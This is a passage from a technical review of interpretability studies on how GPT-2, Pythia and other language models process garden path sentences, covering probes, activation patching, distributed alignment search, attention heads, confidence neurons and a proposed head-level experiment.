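| hunted, the, deer | LEFT-ARC makes "the" depend on "deer" |
| hunted, deer | RIGHT-ARC makes "deer" the object of "hunted", or GEN adds the next word and leaves "deer" without a link |

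The last row is where the readings separate. The most successful probe takes the model's states at the top two words on the stack, $h_{s_1}$ and $h_{s_2}$, and passes them through a small neural network:

$$P(a) \propto \exp\big( e_a^\top\, \text{MLP}([h_{s_1}, h_{s_2}]) + b_a \big)$$

Here $a$ is one of the three actions, and $e_a$ and $b_a$ are a vector and a number learned for that action. Eisape and colleagues compared this MLP probe with two others. One calculates the action probabilities from the distances described above, which assumes more about how the model stores grammar. The other has no stack and uses attention over all the earlier words. They trained the probes on the correct action sequences for the Penn Treebank, a corpus of hand-parsed English. The two probes with a stack used states from GPT-2 small and GPT-2 XL, while the one without a stack used only GPT-2 small.

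The MLP probe found more of the correct links than either alternative. The probe without a stack was better at predicting the next action but worse at producing whole parses. Eisape and colleagues took this as evidence that GPT-2's own representation of syntax may resemble a stack.

### What the probe showed on ambiguous openings

The garden path test extended Futrell and colleagues' NP/Z sentences and compared openings such as "Even though the band left the party" and "Even though the band performed the party". "Performed" makes it implausible to read "the party" as the verb's object. In both GPT-2 models, the surprisal of "went on" was higher after the opening with "left", as expected. Oddly, the verb made no difference to the surprisal of continuations that required the object reading.

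The MLP probe agreed with the first of these results. At the action that separates the readings, it favoured the subject reading more strongly after "performed" than after "left". This is weak evidence that GPT-2 itself links the verb to "party", because the probe's input includes the state at the verb, and the probe could have learned from the treebank which verbs usually take objects.

So Eisape and colleagues also used the probe to change the model's states. They chose an action $a$, such as the one that makes "party" an object, and repeatedly moved the states in the direction that made the probe assign it a higher probability:

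$$\hat{h} = h + \epsilon\, \nabla_h P_{\text{probe}}(a \mid h)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small step size. They did this before the disambiguating word and tried each layer in turn. Edits towards the subject reading made continuations like "went on" more likely, and edits towards the object reading favoured continuations that fit it. The effect was significant at several layers of both models and strongest at layer 2 of GPT-2 small, where the subject continuations became about eight times as likely. (The paper also gives this as 3 nats, but an eightfold change is 3 bits; 3 nats would be a twentyfold change.) Edits through the other two probes did not have the expected effects.

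This result suggests that GPT-2 uses some of the information the MLP probe finds, but it has several weaknesses as evidence about the spike. The surprisal covers the whole continuation up to the full stop, not just the disambiguating word. The edits had less interpretable effects on control continuations that fitted both readings or neither. Eisape and colleagues describe the effects as small in absolute terms. They also made the edits with different probes from the ones that measured the parse. The probes used for editing were trained with much more dropout, which hides random parts of the state so that a probe can't depend on just a few of them.

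### The probe supplies the parser

Hanna and Mueller object that the probe assumes a specific mechanism that the model is unlikely to have. GPT-2 has no stack, and nothing in its training requires one. When the probe parses a sentence, a separate search algorithm keeps the stack and selects the two words the probe compares. Finding the right pair is much of the work of parsing a long sentence, and the algorithm does it. This could also explain why the MLP probe parsed better than the probe without a stack, whatever GPT-2 does internally.

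The choice of actions causes a more specific problem in the deer sentence. In this kind of parser, a word leaves the stack as soon as it becomes a dependent, so "deer" can't become an object until it has collected all its own dependents. If the sentence continued "While the man hunted the deer with white tails", the correct action after "deer" would be GEN, even though "deer" is the object. The probability of GEN therefore covers both the subject reading and every object reading in which the noun phrase continues. Eisape and colleagues acknowledge that the arc-eager set of actions might suit language models better. An arc-eager parser can link "deer" to "hunted" immediately and attach the modifiers of "deer" later.

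Despite these objections, the results support the narrower conclusion that the states at the verb and noun contain information about whether the two words are linked, and that changing those states along the probe's gradient changes the prediction in the expected direction. This doesn't require the model to have a stack. Hanna and Mueller also trained a probe of the same type on Pythia-70m to supplement their analysis of the model's features.

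*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) tested whether a probe recovered the critical link in a sentence and whether the model preferred the grammatical sentence in a matched pair. For most models, the two results disagreed in about 40% to 60% of cases, so a correct parse from a probe was a poor guide to whether the model would get the sentence right.

### Swapping a single direction

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, built a benchmark for this problem. It takes a direction that a probe or another method has found, swaps the model's activation along that direction between two matched sentences, and measures the effect on the next word. Its 29 tasks include six on garden paths:

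| Type | Opening, with the cue in brackets | Next words compared | Accuracy, Pythia-31m | Pythia-1b | Pythia-6.9b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MV/RR | The infant [who was] brought the sandwich from the kitchen | "by" or a full stop | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| MV/RR, longer | The same, followed by "with a new microwave" | "by" or a full stop | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| NP/Z, comma | While the students dressed[,] the comedian | "was" or "for" | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
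| NP/Z, comma, longer | The same, followed by "who told bad jokes" | "was" or "for" | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| NP/Z, verb | As the criminal [slept / shot] the woman | "was" or "for" | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| NP/Z, verb, longer | The same, followed by "who told bad jokes" | "was" or "for" | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Accuracy is the share of sentences in which the model prefers the word the task counts as correct, so guessing gives 0.5. In the comma task, "was" is correct with the comma and "for" without it. The NP/Z tasks come close to measuring the spike, because "was" rules out the object reading. The MV/RR tasks are less direct, because they compare "by" with a full stop and don't test a disambiguating verb such as "tripped".

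Let $b$ be the model's state at some layer and word in one sentence (the base), and $s$ the state at the same place in the matched sentence (the source). If $a$ is a direction of length 1, the swap is

$$b^* = b + \big( (s - b) \cdot a \big)\, a$$

The new state matches the source along $a$ and the base in every other direction. If $a$ only separates object from subject, the swap should change the reading without changing the rest of the state.

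Arora and colleagues measure the effect with a log odds ratio. If $y_b$ and $y_s$ are the correct next words for the two sentences, and $P^*$ is the probability after the swap, then

$$\text{Odds} = \log \left( \frac{P(y_b \mid \text{base})}{P(y_s \mid \text{base})} \cdot \frac{P^*(y_s \mid \text{base})}{P^*(y_b \mid \text{base})} \right)$$

The score is zero if the swap does nothing and positive if the swap moves the prediction towards the source's word. In the earlier example, patching one head moved the log odds of "ran" against a comma from −7.09 to −4.89 bits, so it would score 2.20 bits, or about 1.5 nats. A patch that made the ambiguous sentence behave exactly like the one with a comma would score 9.77 bits, or 6.8 nats.

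### Three ways to choose the direction

The benchmark compares seven ways of finding $a$, including a random direction as a baseline. Three matter most here:

- A linear probe learns to tell the two kinds of sentence apart from the model's states, and its weight vector becomes $a$.
- Difference in means subtracts the average state for one kind of sentence from the average state for the other.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS), a method by Geiger and colleagues, learns the direction whose swap best changes the model's output.

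DAS starts from a random direction and adjusts it to minimise

$$-\sum \log P^*(y_s \mid \text{base})$$

over the training pairs, while the model's weights stay fixed. It is the only one of the seven that takes account of the model's output when it chooses a direction.

Arora and colleagues trained each method on 400 examples per task and tested it on 100 others, at every layer and at the last token of every part of the sentence. They took the best position's score at each layer and averaged these scores over layers to get one score per method on each task. This score doesn't show where in the network the effect is.

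The table gives these scores for the shorter MV/RR task and the shorter NP/Z comma task. It also includes scores for swapping the whole state, which is ordinary activation patching. For models above 70 million parameters, Arora and colleagues trained two versions of the probe, and the table uses the one with the better average across all tasks.

| Pythia model | MV/RR accuracy | DAS | Probe | Whole state | NP/Z accuracy | DAS | Probe | Whole state |
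|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14m | 0.63 | 4.72 | 1.62 | 1.72 | 0.83 | 5.93 | 0.56 | 2.07 |
| 31m | 0.53 | 5.89 | 1.79 | 1.77 | 0.85 | 9.93 | 2.18 | 3.29 |
| 70m | 0.73 | 10.69 | 5.16 | 3.60 | 0.96 | 12.71 | 2.90 | 3.49 |
| 160m | 0.87 | 12.14 | 6.10 | 3.71 | 0.88 | 12.51 | 2.42 | 3.03 |
| 410m | 0.89 | 19.74 | 5.04 | 5.35 | 0.90 | 19.03 | 3.72 | 4.30 |
| 1b | 0.91 | 19.24 | 4.82 | 5.63 | 0.89 | 21.13 | 3.33 | 4.12 |
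| 1.4b | 0.85 | 18.23 | 3.18 | 4.86 | 0.98 | 17.52 | 3.27 | 4.44 |
| 2.8b | 0.82 | 11.90 | 3.99 | 4.60 | 0.93 | 11.57 | 1.94 | 3.94 |
| 6.9b | 0.81 | 16.98 | 2.86 | 4.56 | 0.98 | 16.11 | 2.52 | 3.99 |

DAS has the highest score in every row, and random directions score close to zero. On this evidence alone, DAS seems to be the best way to find the direction behind the garden path effect.

### A large effect without the behaviour

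The result for Pythia-31m on the MV/RR task gives a reason to doubt that conclusion. The model chooses between "by" and a full stop with an accuracy of 0.53, so "who was" hardly ever reverses its preference. DAS still finds a direction that scores 5.89, over three times the probe's 1.79. Assuming natural logarithms, a score of 5.89 means that the swap changes the odds about 360-fold. The model's output normally barely distinguishes the two sentences, so some of this effect must come from training the direction rather than from how the model normally tells them apart.

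Accuracy understates what the model has learned, because a model that prefers a full stop in both sentences scores 0.5 even if "who was" makes "by" several times as likely. The whole-state swap is a better measure of the model's own response to the cue. Averaged over layers, it scores 1.77 for Pythia-31m, roughly a sixfold change in the odds. So the model responds to "who was", but far less than the DAS score suggests.

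The same comparison has a problem where accuracy is high, because DAS scores higher than swapping the whole state even though it changes the state along just one direction. On the NP/Z task, where Pythia-31m reaches an accuracy of 0.85, DAS scores 9.93, the whole-state swap 3.29 and the probe 2.18. Across the table, DAS scores between 2.6 and 5.1 times as much as the whole-state swap.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the state at "deer" has only two numbers. The first records whether there was a comma, but no later component uses it. The second raises the logit of "ran", but it is the same in both sentences. Without the comma the state is $(0, 1)$, and with the comma it is $(4, 1)$. Swapping the whole state changes only the first number, so it has no effect on the prediction. Now swap along the diagonal direction, $a = (1, 1)/\sqrt{2}$:

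$$b^* = (0, 1) + (2, 2) = (2, 3)$$

The swap has raised the second number from 1 to 3, which makes "ran" more likely. The sentences differ only in the first number, which the model doesn't use, but the swap has turned that difference into a change in the second number, which the model does use. A probe or a difference in means would give the first number as its direction, and a swap along that direction would correctly show no effect. DAS would move towards the diagonal, because its training rewards any direction that changes the output.

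This trick works only if the difference is much the same in every pair. A comma or the words "who was" may leave a similar trace each time, but a change of verb varies from pair to pair. The scores fit this explanation. In Pythia-6.9b, DAS scores four times as much as the whole-state swap on the NP/Z comma task (16.11 against 3.99), but only 1.6 times as much on the task that changes the verb (5.37 against 3.27). This is another reason to test verb changes as well as commas when studying the spike.

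### Arbitrary output words as a control

Arora and colleagues knew that DAS might create effects of its own, because in earlier work a version of it had changed the output even of a randomly initialised model. They also found that DAS had some effect in Pythia-1b on two other grammatical tasks at every stage of training, including the start.

To measure the problem, they adapted a control from Hewitt and Liang, who had asked whether a probe could learn arbitrary labels as well as real ones. The control task keeps the sentences but replaces the correct next words with "dog" and "give". For the NP/Z comma task, the swap would have to make "dog" more likely after one version and "give" more likely after the other. There is no reason for a language model to connect a comma with "dog", so the control score measures the power of the method. They calculate selectivity, the score on the real task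 minus the score on the control, at each layer and position, then take the best position and average.

| Pythia model | MV/RR: DAS | Probe | Difference in means | NP/Z comma: DAS | Probe | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31m | 5.19 | 1.45 | 1.22 | 4.87 | 1.96 | 1.75 |
| 1b | 3.36 | 4.92 | 3.36 | 2.85 | 3.26 | 0.91 |
| 6.9b | 2.67 | 2.19 | 2.06 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 0.41 |

In the larger models, the control removes most of DAS's advantage. For Pythia-6.9b, the DAS score falls from 16.98 to 2.67 on the MV/RR task and from 16.11 to 1.35 on the NP/Z task. DAS could connect the comma with "dog" and "give" almost as easily as with "was" and "for". Across all 29 tasks, DAS has an average selectivity of 2.48 in this model, below the probe's 3.79, although its average raw score is nearly three times the probe's.

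However, the control doesn't remove the suspicious result in Pythia-31m. On the NP/Z task, which the model can do, the control halves the DAS score from 9.93 to 4.87. On the MV/RR task, where the model is near chance, it lowers the score only from 5.89 to 5.19. Judged by selectivity, DAS therefore appears to have found a stronger mechanism for MV/RR, the behaviour the model mostly lacks.

The choice of control words may explain this. "Dog" and "give" are both very unlikely after "from the kitchen", while a full stop is natural there, so the model must already have components that promote it. A learned direction can use those components whether or not they normally respond to "who was". The control tests whether DAS can produce any pair of words, but a stricter control would use two words that are as likely as the real ones and unrelated to the ambiguity.

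A probe's selectivity can exceed its original score, because selectivity subtracts the control score, which can be negative. The probe's direction doesn't depend on the output words, so a swap might happen to favour "give" where the correct control answer is "dog". In Pythia-1b, the probe scores 4.82 on the MV/RR task but has a selectivity of 4.92. Small differences in selectivity are therefore weak evidence about which method is better.

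The methods may differ less in where they locate a mechanism than in their scores. In detailed studies of two other tasks in Pythia-1b, Arora and colleagues found that DAS and probes largely agreed on which words mattered most at each layer. If the same is true of garden paths, DAS could help locate the position and layer of an effect even when it exaggerates the effect's size.

### More flexible methods can align almost anything

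Researchers still use DAS to study grammar. *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (2025) applied the one-dimensional version, with the same odds measure, to questions and relative clauses. *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) used DAS to study limits on forming questions, and *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) extended the one-dimensional version to multilingual models.

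DAS assumes that the model stores each property along straight directions, so it could miss the object reading if its representation is more complicated. DAS rotates the model's state, swaps part of the result, and rotates it back. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) also tries invertible neural networks in place of the rotation, which allows for curved representations. It proves that if the transformation can be arbitrarily complex, then under fairly weak assumptions any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it, so finding a match would reveal nothing about how the network works.

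Their experiments also found the match in networks that can't do the task. They tested indirect object identification in Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task, but nonlinear transformations aligned a simple algorithm for it with models of every size. The alignment was perfect even in randomly initialised models. In the 410-million-parameter model, nonlinear alignment was nearly perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 steps. Linear alignment improved roughly in line with the model's performance on the task, and was close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

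This partly supports the restriction to straight directions. It need not conflict with the effects that Arora and colleagues found in an untrained model, because the two studies use different measures. Sutter and colleagues count how often the swap makes the model produce the right name. Arora and colleagues use a log odds ratio, which captures any shift in the odds between two words, even if neither becomes the model's prediction. Reporting both measures would show whether a direction reverses the model's choice between "was" and "for" or only changes the odds.

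Sutter and colleagues' proof that a transformation exists doesn't guarantee that one learned from limited data will work on new inputs, so testing on new sentences is an important safeguard. In CausalGym, no test sentence appears in the training set, but both sets use the same templates and word lists. A direction could pass that test by relying on particular words, and Kumon and Yanaka later found that DAS generalises poorly to new vocabulary. A direction learned from "While the students dressed the comedian" should also work on "While the man hunted the deer" before anyone treats it as the source of the spike.

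## What is known about individual attention heads and neurons

Changing a direction at "deer" can change the prediction, but identifying which heads or neurons produce that direction would require patching or ablating them individually. A search found no studies that do this on garden path sentences. The causal studies of these sentences changed whole states, directions within a state, or the learned features that Hanna and Mueller use in place of neurons. The closest evidence comes from attention patterns on garden path sentences and from experiments on heads and neurons with other constructions.

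### Attention patterns on garden path sentences

In *Incremental Comprehension of Garden-Path Sentences by Large Language Models*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Flan-T5 and RoBERTa on 24 NP/Z sentences from an earlier experiment on people, with and without the comma. Most of their study is about whether the models recover from the initial misreading. They asked the models questions such as "Did the man hunt the deer?" after each part of the sentence, and without the comma all four still favoured "yes" after the disambiguating verb. They analysed attention in only two of the models, a LLaMA-2 with 1,600 heads and RoBERTa-large with 384.

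For each head they subtracted one attention weight from another:

$$\text{sensitivity} = a(\text{deer}, \text{ran}) - a(\text{deer}, \text{hunted})$$

Li and colleagues took the first weight as evidence for the subject reading and the second as evidence for the object reading. Some heads in both models had positive values, and some had higher values when the comma was present. They call this part of their work exploratory, and they did not change any head to see whether the prediction changed.

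In a causal model like LLaMA-2, the first weight describes what the head does at "ran", which is too late to affect the spike. The two weights also belong to different positions, so a head can have high values for both.

Attention to "hunted" is also doubtful evidence for the object reading. In "While the man waited the deer", a head at "deer" would have to attend to the verb to detect that "waited" takes no object, and that attention would support the subject reading. Comparing sentences with and without the comma is complicated because the comma adds a position that can draw attention away from "hunted" whether or not the analysis changes.

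### Why attention weights do not show cause

A head carries information from "hunted" to "deer" as the product of the attention weight and a transformed vector, $a\, x_{\text{hunted}} W_{OV}$, so the weight alone doesn't determine the head's effect. Suppose one head at "deer" gives "hunted" a weight of 0.9, but the transformed vector would change the log odds of "ran" by only 0.1 at full weight. Another head gives "hunted" a weight of 0.2, and its vector would change the log odds by 5. The first head contributes 0.09 and the second contributes 1, but an attention heatmap would make the first look far more important. The calculation also leaves out later components, whose outputs may or may not depend on what a head has written.

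Attention weights can still suggest which heads to test. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of words with several meanings, looked for heads whose attention to the disambiguating word grew during training as the model got better at telling the meanings apart. In the small model Pythia-14M, the clearest candidates were in layer 3. Zero-ablating them hurt performance on the task more than zero-ablating other heads in the same layer whose attention had not grown. At one early point in training, ablating two of the candidates together did much more damage than ablating either alone, so testing heads one at a time would have understated their importance.

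A study of Dutch comes closer to the spike, because it measures surprisal at a critical word. Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, tested ten models on short stories in which, for example, Megan eats a yellow pear but doesn't eat a green apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. "Again" makes no sense there, and the surprisal of "apple" was high. But it was lower than in stories that had not mentioned an apple at all, as if the mention partly made up for the missing event. To find the heads involved, Takmaz and colleagues used attention entropy, which is high when a head spreads its attention over many words:

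$$H_i = -\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j} \log a_{i,j}$$

In one study, researchers selected attention heads whose entropy differed between coherent and incoherent stories, then ablated them. Heads selected in one experiment also had effects in others, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of a shared mechanism. The same procedure would work on garden path sentences, with the entropy measured at "deer".

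### The filler-gap heads in Pythia 1B

Kumon and Yanaka report the most detailed head-level results for a syntactic construction, the filler-gap dependency. In "The man knows who the teacher liked", "who" (the filler) is understood as the object of "liked", so the place after "liked" is empty (the gap). With "that" instead of "who", the verb still needs an object. A model that has linked the filler to the verb should therefore predict a full stop after the first version and a word like "her" after the second.

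They built matched pairs for seven such constructions and for eight constructions with negative polarity items, which are words such as "any" and "ever" that need a context such as a negation, question or condition. The table also shows their control task on capital cities.

| Type | Opening, with the words that differ in brackets | Next words |
|---|---|---|
| Filler-gap, embedded question | The man knows [who / that] the teacher liked | full stop / her |
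| Filler-gap, cleft | It was [the man / clear] that the boss scared | full stop / him |
| Filler-gap, pseudo-cleft | [Who / That] the dancer is listening to | is / you |
| Negative polarity, conditional | The host will sleep [if / while] the guest eats | any / some |
| Control | [Paris / Rome] is the capital of | France / Italy |

Each construction had 200 test examples, counting each pair in both orders. The models were Pythia with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and Gemma 3 with 1 and 12 billion.

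They patched heads, MLP blocks and residual streams, and scored the effect with a variant of the log odds ratio from CausalGym. The original compares two words after one sentence. Their version follows one word, $y_b$, across both sentences, because "some" is acceptable whether or not "any" is:

$$\text{Odds} = \log \left( \frac{P(y_b \mid b)}{P(y_b \mid s)} \cdot \frac{P^*(y_b \mid s, b)}{P^*(y_b \mid b, s)} \right)$$

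Here $P^*(y_b \mid s, b)$ is the probability of the word $y_b$ in sentence $s$ when one component takes its activation from sentence $b$. For filler-gap pairs, the two versions give the same average.

This measure suits the surprisal spike particularly well. If $b$ is the deer sentence with the comma, $s$ is the one without it and $y_b$ is "ran", the first ratio gives the garden path effect, and the second subtracts the effect that remains after the two sentences exchange the component's activations. The score is how much the exchange shrinks the garden path effect. The head in the earlier worked example recovered 1.95 bits in one direction and created 0.10 bits in the other, so it would score 2.05 bits, a total that doesn't show how uneven the two directions are.

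In Pythia 1B, three of the 128 heads stood out at the last word of the opening: 7.5, 7.6 and 9.2 (layer.head, both counted from zero). The same heads mattered across the filler-gap constructions, while the capital cities task had a different pattern. The score for the whole residual stream at the last word also rose sharply around layer 7, where two of the heads are.

Kumon and Yanaka describe the process in three steps. MLP blocks in early layers encode the role of the filler at its own position, heads in the middle layers carry this information to the verb, and later MLP blocks at the verb turn it into a prediction. The three heads also had high scores on 20 sentences from real English text. In the larger Pythia models and Gemma 3, a few heads were also important for all the constructions, but they were in earlier layers.

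For negative polarity items, by contrast, the important components varied across constructions. After "no", some of the contributing attention was in earlier layers than in other constructions, and conditionals and superlatives relied on different heads and MLP blocks at the last word. So a model can use one set of heads or several to process constructions that linguists group together, and there is no way to know in advance which applies to NP/Z, NP/S and MV/RR.

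### Amplifying the heads

Kumon and Yanaka also multiplied the activations of the three heads by factors from 0.8 to 1.5 and ran Pythia 1B on BLiMP, a benchmark of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Factors above 1 raised accuracy on filler-gap sentences or left it unchanged where it was already near the maximum. Accuracy also rose on types of gap that they had not used to find the heads, such as missing subjects.

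Accuracy also rose for several other kinds of sentence, including negative polarity items and sentences with one clause embedded inside another. For subject-verb agreement, all the gains came from sentences where a phrase or clause separates the subject from the verb. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that the heads may track hierarchical structure in general. Amplifying Gemma 3 1B's filler-gap heads by 1.5 raised its accuracy on HANS, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 52.3% to 54.9%, still close to the 50% expected from guessing.

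If the heads do track structure in general, they are natural candidates for the garden path effect, because parsing NP/Z sentences, like parsing filler-gap sentences, depends on whether a verb has an object. But in a filler-gap sentence, a head at the verb attends to the filler, while in the deer sentence, a head at the noun would attend to the verb. The improvement on BLiMP doesn't show that the same heads can do both. Amplifying three random heads from the same layers would show how much of the improvement is specific to these heads.

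### Patching and DAS on new vocabulary

Kumon and Yanaka also used their data to compare patching with DAS. They trained each DAS direction on all but one of the constructions and tested it on the remaining one, first with familiar vocabulary and then with entirely new words. Patching gave similar scores across components on both test sets, but DAS did not generalise to the new words.

The second test set also used a different sentence template for each construction, so the words may not be the only cause. Either way, the learned direction depended on details of the training sentences unrelated to filler-gap dependencies. Other learning rates and training lengths gave similar results.

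DAS also located the mechanism differently from patching. It scored lower than patching when applied to the combined output of a layer's attention heads, even on familiar vocabulary. The gap was especially large in the early and middle layers, which made later layers look relatively more important. Its results were closer to those of patching when it was applied to single heads, though it still slightly overstated the importance of the later layers. Relying on DAS alone to study the garden path effect could therefore lead researchers to look for the responsible heads too late in the network.

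### Units that respond to grammar

Work on smaller parts of the network has mostly used broad tests of grammar. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) studied seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They borrowed a method from neuroscience, where researchers find the brain regions for a task by comparing activity in two conditions. Each unit in their study is a single dimension of the residual stream after a given layer. Many heads and neurons may contribute to its value, so it is not a neuron in the sense used here.

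Researchers recorded every unit's activation at the last token of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences for each of the 67 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP. They compared the absolute values for the two groups with a t-test and kept the 1% of units with the highest scores. The units selected from two halves of the data overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the phenomenon. When they randomly labeled grammatical sentences as "grammatical" or "ungrammatical", the overlap was about 1%.

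Zero-ablating the selected units lowered accuracy on new sentence pairs by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for random units. The drop varied by model, from 0.76 points in DeepSeek to 20.91 in Gemma. No unit was among the top 1% for all 67 phenomena.

Determiner-noun ("these cats"), subject-verb and pronoun-antecedent agreement shared the most units. Phenomena from different kinds of agreement had 15% to 23% of their units in common, while agreement phenomena shared only 6% to 8% with other phenomena. Some of the shared units may respond to odd sentences in general, though, since the units found by replacing words to change only a sentence's meaning overlapped with the agreement units by 13%.

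Kryvosheieva and colleagues left ambiguous sentences to future work, and their method would need changes before it could find the source of the spike. Both versions of a garden path sentence are grammatical, so the method would have to compare "deer" with and without the comma. It should also not take absolute values, because it would then miss a unit that is +2 under the object reading and −2 under the subject reading. Such a unit separates the two readings perfectly, but its absolute value is 2 in both cases.

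MLP neurons are hard to interpret because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Hanna and Mueller cite one that is active for the meanings of songs, objects in containers and historical dates. They used learned features instead, partly to avoid this problem.

### Neurons that change the model's confidence

Some neurons have a clear function that has little to do with syntax. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the last layer that affect how confident the model is but have little effect on which word it gives the highest probability. They call one kind entropy neurons.

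Entropy neurons write large vectors to the residual stream in directions that the unembedding almost ignores. In GPT-2 small, about a dozen of the 768 dimensions have this property. The vector has almost no direct effect on any logit, but it makes the whole state larger. Layer normalisation then divides the state by its size, so every logit shrinks by about the same factor $c$. For any two words $v$ and $w$,

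$$\log \frac{P_{\text{new}}(v)}{P_{\text{new}}(w)} = c\, \log \frac{P(v)}{P(w)}$$

The order of the words stays the same, but the probabilities move closer together.

Stolfo and colleagues confirmed this by ablating neurons both normally and with the normalisation factor held at its original value. The two ablations had about the same effect for 100 random neurons, but holding the factor fixed removed much of the effect for six entropy neurons. They found entropy neurons in models from five families, with up to 7 billion parameters.

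Ablating a neuron of this kind can shrink the spike without changing how the model analyses the sentence. The table uses an invented example to compare this with ablating a head that supports the object reading. Ablating the head raises the weight of the subject reading from 0.05 to 0.10 in the sentence without a comma and has no effect in the sentence with one. Ablating the neuron multiplies all the logits by 0.8 in both sentences. The example assumes that "slept" is a quarter as likely as "ran" under either reading, and that 70 other words share the remaining probability equally.

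| Measure (bits) | Original | Head ablated | Confidence neuron ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of "ran", no comma | 8.90 | 7.93 | 8.23 |
| Surprisal of "ran", comma | 4.67 | 4.67 | 4.97 |
| Garden path effect | 4.23 | 3.26 | 3.26 |
| Log odds of "ran" against "slept", no comma | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.60 |
| Log odds of "ran" against a comma, no comma | −7.09 | −6.04 | −5.67 |

The garden path effect falls by 0.97 bits in both cases. The log odds of "ran" against "slept" distinguish the two cases, because only scaling the logits moves the log odds closer to zero. A more direct check is to repeat the ablation with the normalisation factor fixed. If the spike then returns to nearly its original size, the component was acting on the model's confidence.

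Ablating a neuron could enlarge or shrink the surprisal spike, depending on the neuron. In GPT-2 small, Stolfo and colleagues repeated random passages of text, which makes the model very confident the second time. They then stopped single neurons from rising above their average activation in the first passage. For neuron 11.2378, this cut the entropy of the prediction by up to 70%, so the neuron normally makes the model less confident, and ablating it would be more likely to enlarge the spike. The same change to neurons 11.584 and 11.2123 raised the entropy slightly, which would tend to shrink the spike.

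They also found token frequency neurons, which move the prediction towards or away from the overall frequencies of words. Fixing the normalisation factor doesn't reveal these, because they act on the logits directly. Instead, one can restore the part of the logits that depends on frequency. If $l$ and $l'$ are the logits before and after the ablation, and $v$ holds each token's log frequency minus the average, the corrected logits are

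$$\tilde{l} = l' + \frac{(l - l') \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\, v$$

An effect on the spike that disappears under this correction was an effect of word frequency.

Heads need the same checks, because a head can act through a confidence neuron. When Stolfo and colleagues disabled head 5.1 of GPT-2 small, which helps the model continue repeated text, the activation of neuron 11.2378 fell substantially. A head acting at "deer" could change the surprisal of "ran" by raising or lowering the model's overall confidence in its predictions.

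### A proposed test for single heads

A proposed test, which has no results yet, would look for heads at "deer" that produce the spike and check whether they get their information from "hunted". GPT-2 small is a good first model because it has only 144 heads. Pythia 1B would be a good second model because it would show whether the filler-gap heads help produce the spike.

1. **Patch every head at "deer".** Exchange each head's output between the sentences with and without the comma, and record the change in the garden path effect. Repeat this with "waited" in place of "hunted" and subtract the result, which removes effects of the comma alone. With 24 sets of sentences, this takes 13,824 short runs of GPT-2 small.
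2. **Rule out confidence.** For the heads with the largest effects, compare "ran" with other verbs, then repeat the patch with the normalisation factor fixed and with the frequency correction.
3. **Find out what each head reads.** Take the head's output at "deer" from "While the man waited the deer" and put it into the "hunted" sentence. Then replace only the part that comes from the verb, $a\, x_{\text{hunted}} W_{OV}$, keeping the attention weight as it was. If both changes lower the surprisal of "ran" by a similar amount, the head reads from "hunted".
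4. **Ablate the best candidates together**, in case they act as backups for each other.

The third step needs the change of verb because the state at "hunted" is the same with and without the comma. If replacing the verb's part has little effect, the head may be reading the information from "the" or "deer", where an earlier head has put it. The head may also be attending to different words in the two sentences, which the fixed weight would hide. *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (2023) offers a way to separate these cases. It intervened on the parts of each head that determine where it attends and what it carries, and used the results to trace how information from the context reached a masked word.

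Patching a head can also change where later heads attend. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) prevents this by recording all the attention weights in a normal run and reusing them during the ablation, so later heads receive different information but attend to the same words. In that study, ablation gave similar results with and without this restriction. If the results differ for the deer sentence, part of the head's effect comes from redirecting the attention of later heads.

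For the other two ambiguities, the same steps apply at "lamb", the last word before "remained". For NP/S, the experimenter would compare "The girl found the lamb" with "The girl hoped the lamb", where "hoped" can't take "the lamb" as its object. For MV/RR, the experimenter would compare "The girl fed the lamb" with "The girl given the lamb", where "given" can't be the main verb. In the MV/RR pair with and without "who was", the cue comes before "fed", so the state at that word also differs between the versions and needs patching too.

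If the same heads mattered for NP/Z and NP/S but not for MV/RR, they would probably help determine whether a noun is an object. Heads that mattered for all three would point to a more general role, perhaps the one Kumon and Yanaka suggest for the filler-gap heads. There may also be no small group of heads that accounts for much of the spike. Ding found that the role of the noun phrase is encoded along more than one direction of its states, and many heads may each contribute a little.

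## The feature circuit found in Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b

Hanna and Mueller have made the most direct attempt so far to find out what makes a transformer favour one reading of a garden path sentence. They searched for learned features, rather than heads or neurons, in Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b. They labelled the most influential features by hand, then switched some on or off, which changed the prediction in the expected direction. But the features they found reproduce the models' behaviour poorly, and the quantity they measured isn't quite the surprisal spike.

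### Sparse autoencoders and feature circuits

Single neurons are hard to interpret, probably because a model has to represent far more properties than it has neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate these properties. It takes an activation vector $x$ from the language model, turns it into a much longer list of numbers $f$, and rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from that list:

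$$f = \text{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

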